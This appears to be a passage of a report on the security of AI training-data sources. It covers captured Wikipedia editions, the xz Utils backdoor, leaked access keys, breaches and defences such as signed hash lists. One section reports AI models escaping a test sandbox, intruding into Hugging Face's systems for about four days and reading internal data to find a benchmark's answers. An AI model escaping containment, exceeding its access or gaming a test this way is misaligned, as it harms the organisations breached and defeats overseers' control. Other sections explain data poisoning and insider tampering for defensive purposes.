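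The Scots case may be more troubling for an AI developer. A model can learn about Jasenovac from historians' work in many languages, but there is little other Scots online to correct what it learns about the language. A program trained on those articles to recognise Scots might select similar text and reject genuine Scots.

Large editions attract organised groups too, but they have more people watching. In 2021, election officials for the Russian edition's arbitration committee refused to certify a candidate who had passed the threshold only with suspicious votes. The Signpost reports allegations that a paid-editing business had helped coordinate the votes. The officials acted before the candidate took the seat, whereas the Croatian group had held its posts for years before anyone removed it.

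### How a newcomer took over xz Utils

Control of a volunteer software project can pass to someone new without an election. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils, a free file-compression program included in almost every version of Linux, largely alone and without pay. In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first contribution, a small and harmless improvement. The following spring, accounts with almost no other history began complaining on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the work to somebody else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and soon afterwards was publishing releases.

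In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor, which could have let its author run commands on many of the world's servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. He announced it on 29 March, before the version had reached the standard releases of the main Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though the patience of the operation led many security experts to suspect a state.

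The Serbian Wikipedia also gave newcomers power quickly, which seems to have protected it. Many other people there had the same power and could object, but Collin had almost nobody else to share the work with, so the newcomer he trusted became the main check on the newcomer's own changes.

### Datasets and tools with one or two maintainers

Several programs that turn web pages into training data have been mainly one person's work:

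| Program | Role in preparing training data | Main developer |
|---|---|---|
| img2dataset | Downloads the images in LAION's lists | Romain Beaumont |
| Trafilatura | Extracted the text for RefinedWeb and FineWeb | Adrien Barbaresi |
| Resiliparse | Extracted the text for DCLM, another dataset made from Common Crawl | Janek Bevendorff |
| mwparserfromhell | Removes formatting codes from Wikipedia articles | Ben Kurtovic |
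| fastText | Identifies languages for FineWeb and scores quality for DCLM | Meta, which stopped maintaining it publicly in 2024 |

Other people have contributed to all of these, and there is no evidence that any of the developers is careless or overwhelmed. But if one of them became ill or lost interest, large AI companies would have to decide whether to trust whoever offered to help. LAION has had equally few people maintaining it, as did Common Crawl in the years when it had a single main contractor.

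In February 2026, English Wikipedia's editors agreed to remove about 695,000 links to archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, The Signpost (2026) reports. The site's anonymous operator had used visitors' computers to flood a blog with traffic and had altered some of the saved pages. Nobody had taken over the archive, but the editors had relied for years on an operator they couldn't identify or hold to account.

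The comparison between xz and a dataset holds only in part. A malicious program can act as soon as someone runs it, while tampered data has to survive filtering and training before it has any effect. Many computers install software updates automatically, but a lab chooses when to download a dataset and may use the same copy for years. A hostile dataset maintainer would reach fewer users, and more slowly. However, labs run the programs in the table on their own computers, so a backdoor in one of them could be as dangerous as the one in xz.

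In other respects, data is harder to defend than software. A programmer can read a 20-line code change, but nobody reads a change of 20 million web pages. Jia Tan exploited the same weakness by hiding most of the backdoor in test files that reviewers had no reason to inspect. Freund had a symptom to investigate, whereas models trained on tampered data have scored normally on benchmarks. After his announcement, people could revert to an older version of xz within hours, while a lab that discovers tampered data may have to retrain its model.

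Common Crawl is less exposed to this kind of takeover than a wiki or a hobby project, because it holds no elections and paid staff do most of the work. A group would have to get someone hired or win over one of its few directors. That is harder than gathering votes, but it would leave less public evidence, since Common Crawl has no public records like Wikipedia's records of votes and blocks.

### How long detection took

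The intervals below do not all measure the same thing, because some begin with a complaint and others with the first known act.

| Case | Starting point | Decisive event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian edition | Editors' complaints, about 2007 | Ban on Kubura, November 2020 | About 13 years |
| Chinese edition | First problems in 2013, by one editor's account | Foundation's bans, September 2021 | About 8 years |
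| Arabic and Persian editions | Public concerns about the Persian edition, 2019 | Foundation's bans, December 2022 | About 3 years |
| Scots edition | First articles by the teenager, about 2013 | Reddit post, August 2020 | About 7 years |
| xz Utils | Jia Tan's first contribution, October 2021 | Freund's announcement, March 2024 | 29 months, but only five weeks after the malicious release |

The people who reported these problems usually had no authority over the project. They were ordinary editors, human rights groups, a Reddit user and an engineer who worked on different software. No AI developer appears to have found any of these problems by examining its training data.

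In the Croatian and Chinese cases, the problem was harder to fix than to detect. Editors described it publicly for years, but the local administrators they complained about could block a remedy, and the Foundation was reluctant to overrule a self-governing community. The Arabic editors' protest shows why the Foundation hesitated. Smallbones guessed in 2021 that the next case of this kind might take three or four years to resolve instead of ten. Even at that pace, at least 36 monthly dumps would include the captured edition.

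### Open pressure from governments

A government can also pressure the Foundation directly. On 24 April 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for Washington, DC, wrote to the Foundation, accusing it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda to Americans. Martin asked it to justify its tax-exempt status within three weeks, and noted that AI developers train their models on Wikipedia. If the Foundation lost that status, US donors could no longer deduct their gifts. Martin left the post in May after failing to win enough support in the Senate, and the Foundation kept its status.

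In August 2025 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, a fellow committee member, opened an inquiry into organised attempts to bias Wikipedia. They cited research on anti-Israel editing and on the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation for the names, internet addresses and activity logs of editors whom the English edition's Arbitration Committee had disciplined. The Foundation said it welcomed the chance to answer the committee's questions. In October Senator Ted Cruz sent the Foundation a separate letter about left-wing bias.

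Congress has good reason to ask about foreign manipulation, since the Foundation's bans show that organised editing happens. The request for identities is harder to justify because, although it covered only people who had already broken the site's rules, other editors cannot know whether a later request will include them. Those who work on the most disputed subjects have the most to fear, and if they stop editing, a coordinated group will face less opposition.

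An Indian court order kept a Wikipedia article offline worldwide for about seven months, and presumably out of Wikipedia's data dumps as well. The news agency ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation for defamation in July 2024, and the Delhi High Court ordered the Foundation to disclose details about three editors. That October, the Foundation took down a Wikipedia article about the case after judges objected to it. India's Supreme Court set aside the removal order in May 2025.

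In 2026 Indonesia restricted Wikipedia's editors without blocking its articles. On 25 February its communications ministry ordered internet providers to block the address through which editors log in, because the Wikimedia Foundation had not registered under a national law on online services. According to The Signpost, registration could give the authorities access to user data and let them demand the removal of vaguely defined "prohibited content". People in Indonesia could still read Wikipedia and edit without an account, but they could not create new accounts, and editors who were already logged in stayed so only until their sessions expired.

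This kind of block does the most harm to an edition's defences, because administrators gradually lose their tools while anonymous visitors can keep editing. The Indonesian edition's editors asked the ministry on 9 March to lift the block, but it was still in place the next day. The Foundation said it was talking to the authorities. It risked losing the edition's experienced editors if it refused to register, but registering might force it to hand over information about them.

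### The case that Wikipedia is biased

Some critics believe that one side already controls the English edition of Wikipedia. Larry Sanger, who co-founded the site and left in 2002, argues that it treats many conservative publications as unreliable and lets powerful editors remain anonymous. In a 2024 study for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado measured the emotional tone of passages that mention public figures. He found a mild to moderate tendency to describe right-of-centre politicians more negatively, and some similar associations in an OpenAI language model. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, alleged in March 2025 that at least 30 editors were working together to slant articles about Israel.

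The Foundation usually replies that its staff do not write articles or set editorial policy. Volunteers do both under rules that require a neutral point of view and published sources, and anyone can read their arguments. The Foundation also set up a working group on neutrality in 2025.

Rozado's method cannot easily distinguish bias from accurate reporting of bad news, since a fair account of a politician's criminal conviction will contain negative words. But the Foundation's description of its rules does not rebut his findings, because fair procedures can still produce slanted articles if most of the editors, or most of the sources they accept, lean the same way.

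Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written rival to Wikipedia, in October 2025 to counter what it regarded as Wikipedia's bias. A comparison summarised in The Signpost covered six divisive subjects, including abortion and gun control, and found that both encyclopedias leaned left overall, with Grokipedia somewhat to the right of Wikipedia. This might mean that much of the lean comes from the published sources both rely on. However, Grokipedia adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia, so it is a poor independent check.

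An edition can be biased without being captured. The Croatian group's critics lost their accounts, while critics of the English edition can still edit, vote and appeal. In January 2025, the English edition's Arbitration Committee barred editors on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian dispute from working on the subject. That November, Jimmy Wales said the article "Gaza genocide" fell short of Wikipedia's standards, and editors argued with him rather than simply rewriting it to suit him.

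The Anti-Defamation League's allegation is more specific than the general charge of liberal bias, and in one way more plausible. Thirty people could outnumber the editors who regularly watch a particular group of articles, even though they could not take over the whole English edition. A narrow subject in the English edition may have no more editors defending it than an entire small edition has.

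## What happens when someone with privileged access errs, is hacked or abuses it?

Someone who can change a dataset for every user can do harm without buying a lapsed domain, timing an edit or winning an election. *Insider threat* means harm that someone with legitimate access causes, on purpose or by mistake. A thief who obtains that person's password or key can make the same changes. In cases made public since 2023, mistakes and stolen or mislaid keys have been more common than deliberate abuse.

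### Which accounts and keys can change the data

An ordinary edit to Wikipedia affects one page, and any volunteer can undo it. Site-wide scripts are much more powerful. These small programs run in the browser of everyone who opens a page and can do whatever that person can do on Wikipedia. If an administrator opens the page, a script could delete articles in the administrator's name. The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) counts about a thousand administrators on the English edition but only 15 *interface administrators*, who can edit these scripts. Interface administrators must use two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone. Some Wikimedia Foundation employees and a few elected volunteers have similar rights on every Wikimedia site.

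Scripts run in readers' browsers, not on the machines that produce the dumps. But if a malicious script made edits through volunteers' accounts, the next dump would include any that nobody had reversed. An editor called NYKevin warned in a 2024 essay that these edits would look the same in the site's records as the volunteers' own. Waiting for trusted editors to correct an article before copying it would therefore give less protection if someone else controlled those editors' accounts.

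At Common Crawl, the equivalent power is permission to write to its storage at Amazon. Only an account with this permission can add, replace or delete files. Organisations often give this kind of permission to programs as well as people. A program uses a key, which is a long string of characters, instead of a password. The storage system accepts the key whether the rightful owner or a thief is using it.

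Hugging Face uses keys called access tokens. A token with read permission only lets its holder download files, while one with write permission lets them change the owner's models and datasets, and may let them change the files of an organisation the owner belongs to. Someone who stole a write token for LAION's or EleutherAI's account could therefore affect everyone who later downloads their datasets.

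### The Wikimedia incident of 5 March 2026

Wikipedia's editors can write personal scripts that run only for themselves, and many borrow scripts from one another. On 5 March 2026, while Wikimedia Foundation staff were reviewing the security of these scripts, an employee loaded hundreds of other people's scripts into a staff account on Meta-Wiki, the site where volunteers and staff coordinate their work. Volunteers worked this out from the public edit history and described it in Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026), a ticket in the Foundation's public bug tracker. The employee labelled the edits "testing userjs loads".

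One of the scripts was malicious. According to a volunteer in another ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only*, vandals had used the code against two smaller Russian-language wikis in 2023, and a user of the Russian Wikipedia had posted it in 2024. It had then been inactive for about a year and a half. The script could have done little damage from an ordinary account, but the employee's account had extensive rights across Wikimedia's sites, and the code spread from it to other people's accounts.

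The code was active for 23 minutes, according to a Foundation statement quoted in MalwareTips' *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026). BleepingComputer, a technology news site whose report ThreatCluster republished, estimated that the code had modified about 3,996 pages and replaced the personal scripts of about 85 users. It could not determine how many pages the code had deleted. A Foundation manager said there was no reason to believe that an outsider had attacked the sites that day, that any damage was permanent or that anyone had obtained personal information.

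Staff disabled editing on all Wikimedia sites while they investigated. Wikimedia (2026) said in its technical newsletter that this lasted two hours, while The Signpost reported about one hour, starting at roughly 16:00 UTC. A user reported being unable to edit from 15:32, so the longer figure is probably more accurate.

The Foundation restored the deleted pages and reversed the vandalism without rolling back the whole database, so volunteers lost none of their saved edits. It also switched off personal and site-wide scripts everywhere, then restored both the same day. Personal scripts can now use outside websites only if the Foundation has approved the address. This new restriction broke some harmless tools, including ones that relied on map services, and the Foundation invited their users to request approval for more addresses.

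The new restriction makes it harder for a malicious script to fetch more code from elsewhere, but it does not reduce the power of a staff account. One volunteer complained that the Foundation had for years neglected a more direct protection, requiring two-factor confirmation for every edit to a site-wide script. That might well have slowed or stopped the spread, because a script running in someone's browser cannot normally get a fresh confirmation code from that person's phone. The Foundation said in the following week's newsletter that it was still working to prevent another incident.

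Another volunteer wanted the Foundation to audit the thousands of other scripts that had run during the test, and objected that the Foundation had hidden the page history listing them. A participant replied that a private security ticket covered these questions. It is normal to keep an unfixed security flaw private, but volunteers then cannot confirm how thorough the audit was.

JPxG, who wrote The Signpost's account of the incident, blames the lack of a proper place to test more than the employee. Many of Wikipedia's tools depend on one another, and the only complete set is on the live site, so a realistic test copy would have to reproduce nearly all of Wikipedia. JPxG also suspects that the Foundation employs too few engineers to deal with problems like this. These constraints may explain why the test took place on a live site, but they don't explain the use of such a powerful account,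 since an account without special rights could have loaded the same scripts with much less risk.

The Signpost's account does not mention the dumps, and the timing makes serious contamination unlikely. Wikimedia's monthly dump run had started on 1 March, four days before the incident. The Foundation's statement describes deletions on Meta-Wiki, which contains discussions and policies rather than encyclopedia articles. A later dump of Meta-Wiki's full history could still include vandalised versions that the Foundation had not hidden. The code left the same Russian message, meaning "closing the project", on many pages, so anyone could search the dump for it.

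### The Internet Archive breach of October 2024

The Internet Archive left a key to GitLab, the system in which it kept its code, accessible online for at least 22 months, starting no later than December 2022. The key was in a settings file on one of the Archive's development servers, and teiss, a cybersecurity news site, traces the breach to that file.

An intruder stole an Internet Archive database of users' email addresses, screen names and scrambled passwords. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have leaked, received the stolen file nine days before the breach became public. He found 31 million email addresses in it, according to *The Internet Archive is under attack* (2024), a notice from the University of Hong Kong. teiss reports 33 million, but Hunt is the better source because he had the file. Someone also defaced the Archive's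 website, and at about the same time a different group flooded it with traffic, which required no privileged access. Many news outlets wrongly attributed everything to one attacker.

Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, listed the first repairs in a post quoted in the University of Calgary's *Internet Archive data breach impacts millions of users*. Staff had disabled the code library used for the defacement and were cleaning their systems and improving security. They had not replaced every stolen key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stolen Access Tokens Lead to New Internet Archive Breach* reports that on 20 October, users received an email sent through the Archive's own customer support system. The sender mocked the Archive for leaving the keys in place and said that one of them gave access to more than 800,000 support tickets. The sender's word is not reliable evidence, but the email showed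 that the key still worked.

People who train models on the Archive's holdings mainly need to know whether the intruder changed any saved web pages. Kahle said within days that the Archive's data had not been corrupted. The known damage fits that statement, since it involved accounts, the website's appearance and support messages. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because most of the files behind the Wayback Machine cannot be downloaded in bulk. But HPLT, the European project that made training text from some of the Archive's captures, could compare its earlier copies with the current ones.

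### Exposed keys and intrusions at Hugging Face

In November 2023 researchers at the AI security company Lasso Security searched Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub for access tokens that people had left in public files. They found 1,681 that still worked. SecurityWeek reports that these gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The tokens of 655 users had write permission, and 77 of those could change files belonging to organisations. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* describes the 655 as organisations, but SecurityWeek quotes Lasso directly and is probably right.

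The figure of 77 matters most to other people, because a key to one hobbyist's account puts few users at risk. Lasso could have changed projects including Meta's Llama 2, the multilingual model Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia models. According to The Decoder, the researchers could also have altered 14 widely used datasets. The keys' owners had exposed them by pasting them into code and publishing it, and nobody had broken into Hugging Face to get them. Web developers had published the working keys that Truffle Security later found in Common Crawl in the same way.

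Lasso warned the owners, and several large companies cancelled their keys the same day. No evidence has emerged that anyone used the keys to alter a model or dataset. But Lasso found the keys by searching public pages, so others could have found them earlier. Cancelling a key does not undo changes already made with it, so an affected steward would also have needed to compare its current files with a copy made before the leak.

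Intruders have since reached Hugging Face's own systems twice. In 2024 the company discovered unauthorised access to passwords and keys that users had stored on Spaces, its service for running demonstration apps. Gülen (2024) reports in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* that the company hired outside experts and informed law enforcement and data protection authorities.

The second intrusion was more serious. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intruder entered through the system that processes uploaded datasets, then obtained keys used by the company's own services and read some internal datasets. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI models were responsible. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the models had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking in Hugging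 Face's data for the answers to a security benchmark. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the models had tampered with public models or datasets, and it checked that its published software was clean. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. It also changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had delayed its response.

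These findings are reassuring but limited. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that an intruder may have been able to change files even if investigators find no unauthorised change. In this case, the models were trying to pass a test, and altering LAION's lists or EleutherAI's text would not have helped. An intruder trying to poison training data might have used similar access differently.

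Smaller stewards would struggle to investigate an intrusion of this size. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own computers. A volunteer association might not have the computers, the staff or even the logs to do the same.

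### How archive.today's operator altered saved pages

The anonymous operator of archive.today controlled the whole site, so they did not need to steal a key to misuse it. The dispute that led to the site's removal from the English Wikipedia began in 2023, when the blogger Jani Patokallio wrote about how the site worked and who might run it. In January 2026 the operator started using visitors' computers to flood Patokallio's blog with traffic. On 7 February, Wikipedia's editors began a formal discussion about whether to keep linking to the site.

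The flood was a strong argument against sending readers there, but it did not show that the saved pages were false. Then, on 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had replaced one of the operator's own aliases with Patokallio's name in some of them. Two days later, the editors closed the discussion, in which more than 200 of them had taken part, and decided to remove the links. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that the Foundation had said it would step in if the volunteers could not agree.

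Editors use archived pages as evidence of what a website showed on a given date, so a few altered pages cast doubt on all the others. Tom's Hardware reports that the links appeared on about 400,000 Wikipedia pages and that an estimated 15% of the links were irreplaceable. If that estimate is right, roughly 104,000 of the 695,000 links have no substitute. Other language editions must decide for themselves whether to block the site. The French edition also blocked it, but an administrator on Meta-Wiki declined to block it on every wiki without a wider discussion.

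Nobody has established how many pages the operator changed or for how long. Editors were already suspicious because of the attack on Patokallio's blog, and the inserted name gave them something specific to look for. They might never have noticed an operator who had no public feud and changed a date or a casualty figure. Common Crawl's staff and directors are named, so its users at least know whom to hold responsible, but they too rely on the organisation not to rewrite old pages.

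### Comparing the cases

| Case | Access held | Time to detection | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia, March 2026 | Staff account with rights on many sites | Minutes; the code ran for 23 | About 3,996 pages and 85 users' scripts changed; about two hours without editing | Staff reversed the changes and restored scripts the same day |
| Internet Archive, October 2024 | Stolen keys, one exposed since at least December 2022 | Unclear; Hunt had the stolen file nine days before the public knew | Details of 31 million accounts stolen; support tickets exposed | Staff repaired the website, but a stolen key still worked on 20 October |
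| Hugging Face keys, 2023 | 655 users' keys with write permission | Unknown; Lasso found them in November 2023 | No known changes to data | Owners cancelled keys after Lasso's warning |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Keys used by the company's services | About four days | Internal datasets read; no evidence of changes to public data | Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced keys |
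| archive.today, 2026 | Complete control of the site | Unknown; evidence emerged on 18 February | Some saved pages altered; about 695,000 links in doubt | Editors are replacing links, but about 15% have no substitute |

The code that was detected fastest was the easiest to notice, because it left a message on the pages it changed. The Internet Archive's intruder also announced the theft, first on the website and then by email. These detection times are therefore a poor guide to how quickly anyone would notice a few altered captions in a dataset of billions if the person who altered them wanted the changes to last.

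Wikimedia could recover because its page histories held good earlier copies and showed which pages had changed. Wikipedia's editors had no such histories for archive.today, so they had to stop trusting the whole collection.

### What is known about access at Common Crawl and LAION

Common Crawl's storage provides a check on its staff, though probably not by design. If someone replaced part of an old crawl, the public file records that Reisner examined would show a suspiciously recent date. The dates would not reveal a change made before publication, because every file in a new crawl is recent. Common Crawl's experiment with distributing a crawl through Hugging Face could add another check, since users could compare the two copies, but it also creates a second set of credentials to protect.

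LAION publishes through Hugging Face, which records changes to a dataset and lets users request earlier versions. An intruder's changes will reach labs that request the latest version, but not labs that keep requesting a version from before the intrusion. Hugging Face also lets organisations give members different levels of access, so people other than LAION's founders and project leads may be able to upload its data.

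Users most need to know how many people and programs can replace a published file, whether those people must use two-factor authentication, how soon the steward cancels a departing member's access, and whether anyone receives an alert when an old file changes. Common Crawl's tax returns and crawl announcements do not include this information, and neither do LAION's release notes. Stewards could publish it without naming the people involved or helping an intruder. The English Wikipedia goes further and publishes both the names of its interface administrators and the rules they must follow.

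The best-known defences against data poisoning do not cover insiders. Carlini and colleagues state that their proposals assume honest maintainers and a published list that no insider or intruder has altered. They assumed this because users already trusted the maintainers and relying on that trust was the quickest way to put protections into use. The assumption was reasonable for a study of attacks by outsiders, but someone with LAION's upload rights could change any link or caption in the dataset, which an outsider could not do by buying an expired domain.

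That person could also replace the hashes. If LAION's table contained a new link and the new picture's hash, a user who checked the hash would accept the picture. Two-person approval and digital signatures are possible remedies. Carlini and colleagues took the simpler precaution of storing their own copy of the hashes in Google's cloud for datasets where they had nearly all the original images. An intruder at LAION could not change that copy without also gaining access to Google's storage. But the copy protects only users who know about it and compare the two sets of hashes, and it does not cover captions.

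## Which technical protections would work, and against what?

Cheap, well-understood tools can stop almost anyone from secretly changing a dataset after its steward has published it. Keeping false material out before publication is much harder, because these tools cannot detect that a page was already false when the crawler copied it.

### Hashes

The protection that needs the fewest resources is a published list of hashes. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Hashes for 5.5 billion images, about the number in LAION-5B, take up 176 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space the images do.

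A steward that publishes whole files needs a much shorter list of hashes. A recent Common Crawl archive has about 100,000 files in each of its three formats, so the list would fit in 10 megabytes. A machine that reads one gigabyte a second could compute the hashes in about 33 hours, which would cost $165 at $5 an hour.

Hashes protect against someone who buys a lapsed domain and changes the picture at a listed address, but only if users check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older lists of celebrity photographs, came with hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one of the six could check the hashes. LAION-5B's original hashes covered the text of each address and caption but not the image, so they could not reveal a changed picture.

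Strict checking also discards many harmless images. The researchers had the original Conceptual Captions 3M files and downloaded the images again from the same links in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who rejected every mismatch would lose 62% of the images still online and keep a third of the original dataset. If the loss was steady, it came to about 20% a year.

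A *perceptual hash*, which changes little when a website resizes or recompresses a picture, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can design a harmful image to match one, so they mainly protect against accidents.

A better compromise might be to reject an image only if both the image and the domain's owner have changed. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to search for past attacks. Among domains with more than ten images in Conceptual Captions 3M, the search flagged three, and two still had their original owners. The rule would therefore discard far less than strict checking. It would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain, and nobody appears to have tested the rule as a defence.

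LAION could also remove links to expired domains before anyone buys those domains. The images in LAION-400M came from 5.6 million domains. Carlini and colleagues limited their own checks for expired domains to 500 a second, and at that rate checking all 5.6 million would take about three hours. LAION could run this check every month and remove links to expired domains from the version that new users download.

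A file can match its published hash and still be wrong. In September 2025, OloffTheMeta (2025) reported in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* that a combined file of English Wikipedia articles was about three times its usual size. Another user noticed that the accompanying list of hashes had shrunk from 124 kilobytes to 476 bytes. A Wikimedia Foundation engineer suspected that a job had repeatedly run out of memory and restarted, each time adding the articles to a leftover file. If the software had then computed a hash from the oversized file, every user's copy would have matched it. Comparing the file's size with the previous month's would have revealed the fault before publication.

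Wikimedia's new exports partly address this. The software creates the list of SHA-256 hashes only after an export succeeds, so users who find the list know the export finished.

### Signed file lists

Someone who can replace a file can often replace the hash beside it. The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes widely used free software, tells users that a hash can confirm that a file downloaded correctly but does not guarantee that it is authentic. Apache's release managers sign every official release so that users can check its authenticity.

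To sign a dataset, a steward uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to produce a signature from the list of hashes. It also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list. Since the list contains every file's hash, one signature covers the whole dataset.

Small organisations often find it hard to keep a key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing system for software, avoids this problem. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains, the publisher logs in through an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a certificate that soon expires. The publisher signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Users check the log instead of maintaining their own list of trusted keys. *Sentry* (2025) adapts Sigstore's format to machine learning files.

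Signing is already in use for AI models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a model-signing standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that works with Sigstore or with ordinary keys. Nvidia uses the standard to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue. Like a model, a dataset is a set of files, so a steward could probably sign it with similar tools.

A signature reveals any change made by a host, or by a thief who has only the upload key. It gives no protection if the thief also has the signing key, so the steward should store the two keys separately. The signed list also needs a date and a version number, because a host could supply an old version with a valid signature.

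*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that a Sigstore signature does not record which website delivered a file. This matters less for datasets, because a file that passes the signature check is the one the steward signed, wherever the user got it.

### Random or delayed dumps

Hashes and signatures don't protect against vandalism that is already in a Wikipedia article when the software copies it. One of Carlini and colleagues' two suggestions is to copy the articles in random order, so that a vandal could time an edit correctly only by luck.

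Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and volunteers take 2.5 hours to reverse a bad edit. A single bad edit gets into the dump only if the software copies the article during those 2.5 hours. The chance of that is 2.5/24, or about 10%, so about 90% of articles are protected. Spreading the copying over 48 hours would raise this to about 95%.

This calculation assumes that the vandal does not repeat the edit and that every edit lasts for the average time. The researchers' figures imply that about 10% of reversals take more than a day. If someone makes an edit that lasts that long just before the copying starts, the software will copy it. These edits alone account for a 10% failure rate, and some shorter-lived edits would also get through, so the actual protection is probably somewhat below 90%.

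Under the old, predictable order, an attacker who knew the exact minute would succeed almost every time, compared with about one time in ten under a random order. The researchers' 6.5% estimate for the old order is lower than this 10% failure rate because it was deliberately low, to allow for errors in the attacker's timing.

The researchers also suggested a review period before release. They estimated that allowing a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism.

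Delaying a monthly publication by a day does little harm. But the delay would help less in small editions, where a bad edit may go unnoticed for weeks, and would not help at all in a captured edition.

### Two-person approval

Two-person approval prevents anyone from replacing a published file alone. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely supported standard for software security. One of its examples is SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project where a contractor with access to the code changed it to redirect money to themselves. A second reviewer might have caught the change.

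When a change to a dataset affects 20 million pages, too many to read, a reviewer can check the program that made the change, the number of records it added, removed and altered, and a random sample of the results. If a change was meant to remove one newspaper's pages but altered captions from thousands of other websites, the reviewer would see this in the totals.

Requiring a second person to approve each change protects against a stolen password or one person's mistake, but not against two people working together or a reviewer who approves everything. The reviewer also has to be independent of the person making the change, which is hard to arrange in a project as small as xz Utils.

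One person should still be able to take a dataset offline, because illegal images might otherwise stay available while a volunteer waited overnight for a colleague's approval. The steward could require a second person's approval to restore the dataset or publish a replacement.

### Public logs and Common Crawl's ledger

An *append-only log* is a public record that its operator can add to, but whose existing entries nobody can secretly change or remove. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates, and Carlini and colleagues proposed something similar for datasets.

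In a common design, the software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash represents the whole list. Changing any entry changes that final hash. A list of 5.5 billion images needs 33 rounds, so a user needs only 33 hashes, about a kilobyte of data, to confirm that one image belongs to the list, instead of downloading the whole 176-gigabyte list.

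A public log is especially useful against a steward, or an intruder in its systems, that sends one lab a different dataset than it sends everyone else. Both versions might carry valid signatures, but only one would match the log. The log does not show whether an entry was correct when it was added, and it helps only if someone checks the files against it.

Common Crawl planned a log of this kind with Constellation Network, a blockchain company. In October 2024, Crowdfund Insider's *Common Crawl Foundation, Constellation Network, Seek to Bridge Blockchain, AI* reported that the original plan was to start with part of the data on a test network. That December, Constellation Network (2024) announced the launch of a customised blockchain for the archive. In the same press release, Skrenta said he was looking forward to making validation part of Common Crawl's "standard distribution".

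In April 2025 Common Crawl (2025) said it would record hashes of its data on a blockchain so that anyone could verify a copy wherever it was stored. It expected delivery "later this year" but does not appear to have announced it since. Constellation Network's website still described Common Crawl as a partner in mid-2026. But in September 2026 the menu on Common Crawl's site, shown with its blog post *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, linked to indexes, statistics and errata but not to a way of verifying files. The project may be late, or the two organisations may have dropped it.

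Common Crawl could get most of the benefit without its own blockchain. It could sign the 10-megabyte list of hashes for each crawl, record the signature in Sigstore's public log, and give copies of the list to several universities. If Common Crawl later rewrote a file to remove a publisher's pages, the old hash could stay in the log, because nobody can reconstruct a web page from a hash.

### Independent mirrors

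Clarkson University in New York State hosts one of the mirrors of the Wikimedia Foundation's downloads. In the discussion of the faulty 2025 dump, the Foundation's engineer wrote, "the more backups and mirrors, the better".

A mirror that updates automatically will also copy an intruder's changes, perhaps within hours. It is useful as a check only if it keeps old versions and uses different login credentials from the steward's.

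Each mirror is also another organisation to trust. SLSA cites a researcher who ran mirrors for several popular software collections and could have used them to distribute malicious programs. Users should therefore check a mirror's files against the steward's signed list. Mirrors that keep old versions have to delete private or illegal material when the steward does, or it will remain available.

Common Crawl's copy on Hugging Face includes only crawls from 2026 onwards, according to *Common Crawl*, a documentation page for the data processing program Daft. But even an organisation that can't afford to store the whole archive could keep a copy of the hashes for all of it.

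### Rebuilding derived datasets

The most demanding check is to repeat the refiner's work by running the same programs on the same source files and comparing the results with the published dataset. Software developers call this a reproducible build. The check can reveal text that someone added after filtering, even if the refiner signed the final files.

Rebuilding a small sample of files is often enough to detect tampering. Suppose someone added 250 false documents to a dataset of 100,000 files, with no more than one in any file. If an outside researcher rebuilds a random 1% of the files, the chance of including at least one altered file is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If all 250 documents are in the same file, the chance falls to 1%. The researcher could improve those odds by first looking for files of unusual size.

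This works only if the refiner publishes its code, its exact list of source files, the versions of all its programs and any random settings. Some steps are hard to repeat exactly. A language model that rewords pages may produce different text on different hardware, and a program that removes duplicates may keep a different copy if it reads the files in another order. A researcher may therefore have to compare the documents themselves instead of relying on a single hash.

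Researchers can partly rebuild LAION's lists, because the WAT files that supplied the links and captions still exist. They could also check a sample of captions against those files, which would be especially useful against tampering by an insider.

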